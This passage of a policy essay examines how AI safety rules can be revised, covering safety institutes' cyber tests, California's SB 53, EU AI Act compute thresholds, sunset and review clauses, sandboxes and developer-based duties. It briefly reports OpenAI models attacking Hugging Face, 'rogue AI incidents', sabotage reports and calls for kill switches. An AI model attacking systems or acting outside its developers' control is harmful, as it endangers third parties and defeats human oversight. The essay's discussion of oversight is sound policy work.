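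This was easier because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, models went from first succeeding on an easy network to consistently succeeding on the hardest one in less than eight months. An institute has to keep building new tests if it wants them to distinguish between dangerous models, so early funding only helps if it continues.

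The test also provided an outside check on OpenAI's own risk rating. The institute judged that the result supported the company's decision to rate both models "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its safety framework.

The American institute has had a less stable history. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023, with an initial budget of about $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more commercial mission, which includes opposing foreign regulation of American technology that the administration considers burdensome. The center continued to test models for cyber and biological dangers and began to assess Chinese models as well.

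Karnofsky's suggestion to build expert institutes before giving them power carries a risk, as the American case shows. A new administration can redirect an institute without abolishing it. Some of the expertise survives, but people who wanted an independent check on American companies have less reason to rely on the institute.

### Where the capacity came from

These institutions are evidence that early investment works, but company safety frameworks explain only part of their success. Britain announced its £100 million in April 2023, five months before Anthropic published the first framework. The institute built its skills with government money and by hiring researchers, many of whom had worked on AI elsewhere.

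Frameworks contributed more to METR's work. They created demand for tests of dangerous capabilities, and METR now reviews the risk reports produced under Anthropic's framework. But the framework did not require the employee-like access of October 2026. Anthropic attributed that access to a commitment it made in September and to the White House Accord, which it had just signed. Donors paid for much of the evaluation work, and political pressure led to the access.

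This weakens the claim that imperfect rules produce capable institutions by themselves. California has had a reporting law since January, but it does not create a team like Britain's to study the reports. A government that adopted a crude reporting rule and spent nothing on analysts might learn little from it.

### Whether the findings changed any rules

Most changes so far have been to companies' practices. OpenAI altered its training and monitoring after studying its incidents, and Anthropic revised its first sabotage report after METR's questions. Changes to binding rules take longer, but a few may be coming.

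In August, about a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). On November 18, the governor's office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a task force and a rapid review by government agencies, and it strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

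One benefit of California's early law, SB 53, is that legislators and companies that want stronger rules can propose amendments to an existing text, and the state already has an office that receives reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how the state implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

But the demand for change came mainly from a public attack that the law did not cover. The governor also made the announcement six weeks before the first summary of California's own incident reports was due. Officials may have learned something from the confidential reports, but the public can't yet see any sign that they did.

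## Whether rules can be designed to be revised

A government still has to change its rules to act on what it learns from incident reports. In the two-period example, early adoption was much more worthwhile when rules were easy to change, and lawmakers can influence how easy that is when they draft a rule. This matters for AI because modest rules have tended to pass first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

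### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause gives a rule an end date. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes two main kinds, a clause in a single statute and a general sunset law that puts many agencies or programs on a timetable. Opponents of a rule normally need a majority to repeal it, but with a sunset clause its supporters need a majority to keep it. An outdated AI rule would then expire if nobody cared enough to defend it.

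The evidence on how often temporary laws lapse is mixed. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that temporary laws grew from 3.49 percent of all laws in the first term of Israel's parliament to 15.41 percent in its 19th. Most of them had expired, although scholars had commonly assumed that such laws hardly ever end. However, WFD (2022), a British organization that supports parliaments, finds that sunset clauses often fail to end emergency measures. Both findings can be true, since some temporary laws serve a purpose that ends by itself, while governments tend to go on wanting emergency powers.

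Neither source gives the share of laws that legislators renewed unchanged, but the USA PATRIOT Act shows how renewal can go. Congress passed it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. It kept extending those two until Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government had used one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that practice in 2015, when the provisions came up for renewal again, and let both lapse in 2020. The end dates forced votes, but the biggest reform came only after legislators and the public learned how the government was using the law.

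Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes from the experience of US states that sunset laws work best when lawmakers might really let a program end. Otherwise the expiration dates become "symbolic deadlines." The underlying study covered economic effects, so it offers little evidence about safety.

A useful rule can also lapse by accident. In July 2023 the US government lost its authority to enforce security standards at more than 3,000 chemical facilities that terrorists might target. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Even a small risk of lapsing adds up over repeated renewals. If a sound rule has a 90 percent chance of renewal every three years, its chance of surviving four renewals is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

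The legal scholar Gersen favors temporary laws for some newly recognized risks but warns that they have a "potential political dark side." One danger is that legislators can use renewal as leverage. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes sunset laws as a key tool that state legislatures use against the executive branch. An AI safety office that depended on regular renewal might avoid offending legislators, or the companies that lobby them.

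For AI, a sunset clause is better suited to preemption than to safety duties. If Dean Ball's three-year bar on certain state laws lapsed by accident, states would regain their powers, and Congress could take them away again. If a reporting duty lapsed, nobody could recover the reports that companies did not write in the meantime.

### Scheduled reviews

A review clause keeps a rule in force but requires someone to reassess it by a certain date. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office studied how nine federal agencies had reviewed their existing rules. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do led to changes more often. A deadline alone seems to do little to prompt changes, though this doesn't show that scheduled reviews are useless, because agencies probably chose to review rules they already suspected were faulty.

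The EU's first amendment to its AI Act, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, did not come from a scheduled review either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards that companies needed. They published the first standard only in October 2026. The Commission's consultations with companies and others also revealed that national authorities had been appointed late.

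In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real." She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU has only given itself more time.

California is now conducting its first yearly review of SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update them. The department can only advise, and the Legislature would have to pass a bill to change anything. The review therefore does not by itself ensure that the law stays current, although *From veto to victory*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, describes it that way.

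The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also requires the department to consider whether a developer can tell early if the law covers it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favor measures such as computing power and revenue. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had urged the state's expert group to add other criteria, including how closely a measure tracks risk and how hard it is to evade. The statute's list includes neither, although it does call for definitions that reflect technological developments.

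A yearly schedule for revising rules can easily miss important evidence. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Six months later, Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less computing power than the threshold. The department can still consider this evidence on its own, but the public can't comment on it in this round.

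### Letting an agency change the definition

A legislature can let an agency change a definition directly, so that each update doesn't require a new bill. The EU did this with the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold and add other measures as technology develops. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. They normally have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

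The Commission has had this power since August 2024 but apparently has not used it to change the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for companies to contest their models' classification. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though dozens of models were about to pass the threshold.

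The legal procedure is therefore probably not the main obstacle. It is harder to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, and the power to change it quickly is of limited use until officials know. Raising it would also exempt more of the powerful models that companies train efficiently, although the Commission can designate some of them individually.

California twice considered a similar power. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power "to address opposition concerns," according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and replaced it with the yearly recommendations.

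Opposition to such powers is understandable. Critics commonly worry that companies may find it hard to plan, that an agency may extend a law far beyond its original purpose, and that the agency may lack the expertise to choose well. Arnold and Bernardo, who describe these worries, still consider updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a law with a fixed threshold will by default stop covering the right models.

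### Testing rules in a sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with a limited number of customers. This could make rules easier to revise because the regulator can see how a rule affects a few companies before applying it to everyone.

Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016 and reported the next year that about 90 percent of the companies in the first group that completed testing had continued toward a wider launch. In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox. These results suggest that sandboxes help companies reach the market and attract investors. Neither the regulator nor the researchers measured whether customers suffered less harm or whether the regulator wrote better rules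 afterward.

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox in operation. The amendment postponed the deadline by a year, to August 2, 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

Sandboxes also work poorly for the most severe dangers. Limiting a trial of a payments app to 1,000 customers limits the losses if the app has a fault. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a single customer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sandboxes are more useful for rules about medical or hiring software, where each error affects a few people and supervisors can stop the trial.

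### Duties on the developer

Lawmakers could avoid some revisions by placing duties on a developer as a whole, instead of on each model above a certain size. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in 2025, and suggested that the law might apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development.

Such a company would have to manage the risks of all its models, including efficient ones and those that only its own staff use. Under SB 53, Anthropic can leave its models below 10^26 operations out of its legally required framework, but a spending test would not allow this. The spending threshold would still need occasional updates, but a leading developer's total spending doesn't necessarily fall when training becomes more efficient, because it can use the savings to train more models.

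SB 53 already does this in a small way. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees whatever model they work on, and its $500 million revenue test includes a company's affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the extra duties by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary.

Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, because the special risks of advanced models come from the models and not from who makes them. They also wrote that computing power correlated strongly with advanced capabilities. Kaplan's disclosure has weakened the second point, but the first is still a good objection. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold in 2025. Yet US government tests indicated that these models were far easier to hijack than similar American ones. A cheap model from a small company could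 also escape a spending test.

A law could combine the approaches by covering every model from the largest developers and any other model that crosses a threshold for computing power or capability. The threshold would still need updating, but an outdated one would no longer exempt the companies most likely to build the most dangerous models.

### How far rules fall behind

Anthropic's record and the EU's first amendment allow a rough comparison of how quickly models and rules change. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, an average of one leading model every three months. It revised its safety framework eight times in 34 months, about once every four months, but the two major rewrites took 13 and 16 months. The EU published the AI Act on July 12, 2024, and adopted its first amendment, the European Parliament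 and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on July 8, 2026, almost 24 months later.

Suppose again that training methods become three times as efficient each year. After m months, a model needs 1/3^(m/12) as much computing power to reach the same ability, so a fixed compute threshold becomes too high by a factor of 3^(m/12).

| Event | Average interval | Leading Anthropic models in that time | A fixed compute threshold becomes too high by a factor of |
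|---|---|---|---|
| New leading Anthropic model | 3 months | 1 | 1.3 |
| Any revision of Anthropic's framework | 4 months | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| California's yearly review | 12 months | 4 | 3 |
| Major rewrite of Anthropic's framework | 14.5 months | 5 | 3.8 |
| First amendment of the EU AI Act | 24 months | 8 | 9 |

A threshold that was right when the EU passed its law would therefore be about nine times too high by the time the law was first amended. California's review would reduce that to three times, but only if legislators acted on the recommendation at once. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 took effect, unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure with a two-thirds vote.

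These intervals show how often rules changed but don't measure how quickly they could have. The EU took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, and a delegated act could be faster. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, expected major updates to become harder after the Act passed. The EU still made one, though it was mainly a delay.

Some parts of a law go out of date faster than others. A duty to report incidents can stay the same when a new model comes out, but a compute threshold or a list of required tests may need to change. Legislators can put lasting duties in a statute and leave the thresholds and tests to an agency.

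### When revision weakens a rule

Critics of weak frameworks can object that easy revision also helps people who want less oversight. The history of SB 53 gives them some support. Besides removing the power to update definitions, legislators raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, which helps to explain why the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators made these changes before the bill became law, but similar pressure would probably affect later revisions, because companies know what a rule costs them and the public may hardly notice a change in a definition.

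Revision can also make rules stricter, especially after an alarming event. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor acted in September 2026 amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. The recommendations that followed in November include independent oversight and emergency shutdowns of dangerous models. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. In this case public attention was more effective than the scheduled review.

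### Making bad revisions harder

One proposed safeguard is to make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. The EU's AI Act does this with its list of high-risk uses. The Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses significant risks and the removal doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. Similarly, since 1987 the US Clean Water Act has generally barred regulators from renewing a pollution permit on weaker terms, with exceptions for technical mistakes and some kinds of new information.

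Without such exceptions, this safeguard would also preserve rules that are too strict. It would have stopped Anthropic from relaxing its overactive biology filters, for example. Companies might also promise less to begin with, as Karnofsky says he would have urged Anthropic to do. A better version would allow loosening but require stronger evidence for it than for tightening.

A second safeguard is to require reasons for changes. Under SB 53, a large developer has to review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Giving a justification is easy for a company that has learned something, but awkward for one that is only responding to a rival's lower standards. A similar expectation discouraged careless changes to Anthropic's filters. But a company can usually find an acceptable reason, as Anthropic did when it excluded more insiders from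 its security standard.

Outside reviewers can test the reasons given for a revision. Under SB 1047, a board independent of the Department of Technology would have had to approve the yearly updates. An outside evaluator could also use a company's unpublished evidence to assess a proposed loosening of its framework before it took effect. This would help most if the company could not choose the evaluator, and if small clarifications were exempt so they did not wait weeks for approval.

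Legislators can also limit which changes an agency may make. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause, which might let an agency extend a law only to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a particular danger. The agency could then lower an outdated compute threshold without a new statute, but it could not start regulating ordinary chatbots. A clause could also bar the agency from exempting a model that still poses a serious risk.

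Of these devices, a delegated power with a purpose clause, published reasons and outside approval comes closest to making good revisions easier without also making bad ones easier. Developer-based duties help by reducing how often thresholds need to be revised. A sunset clause on a safety duty is the least selective device because it makes sound and faulty rules equally easy to end.

Legislators would still have to approve such a power. Opponents of SB 53 objected to letting the Attorney General update its definitions, and legislators dropped that provision before the bill passed. They may find it easier to add now, since the recent incidents have increased support for stricter rules and Anthropic's disclosure has shown how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date.
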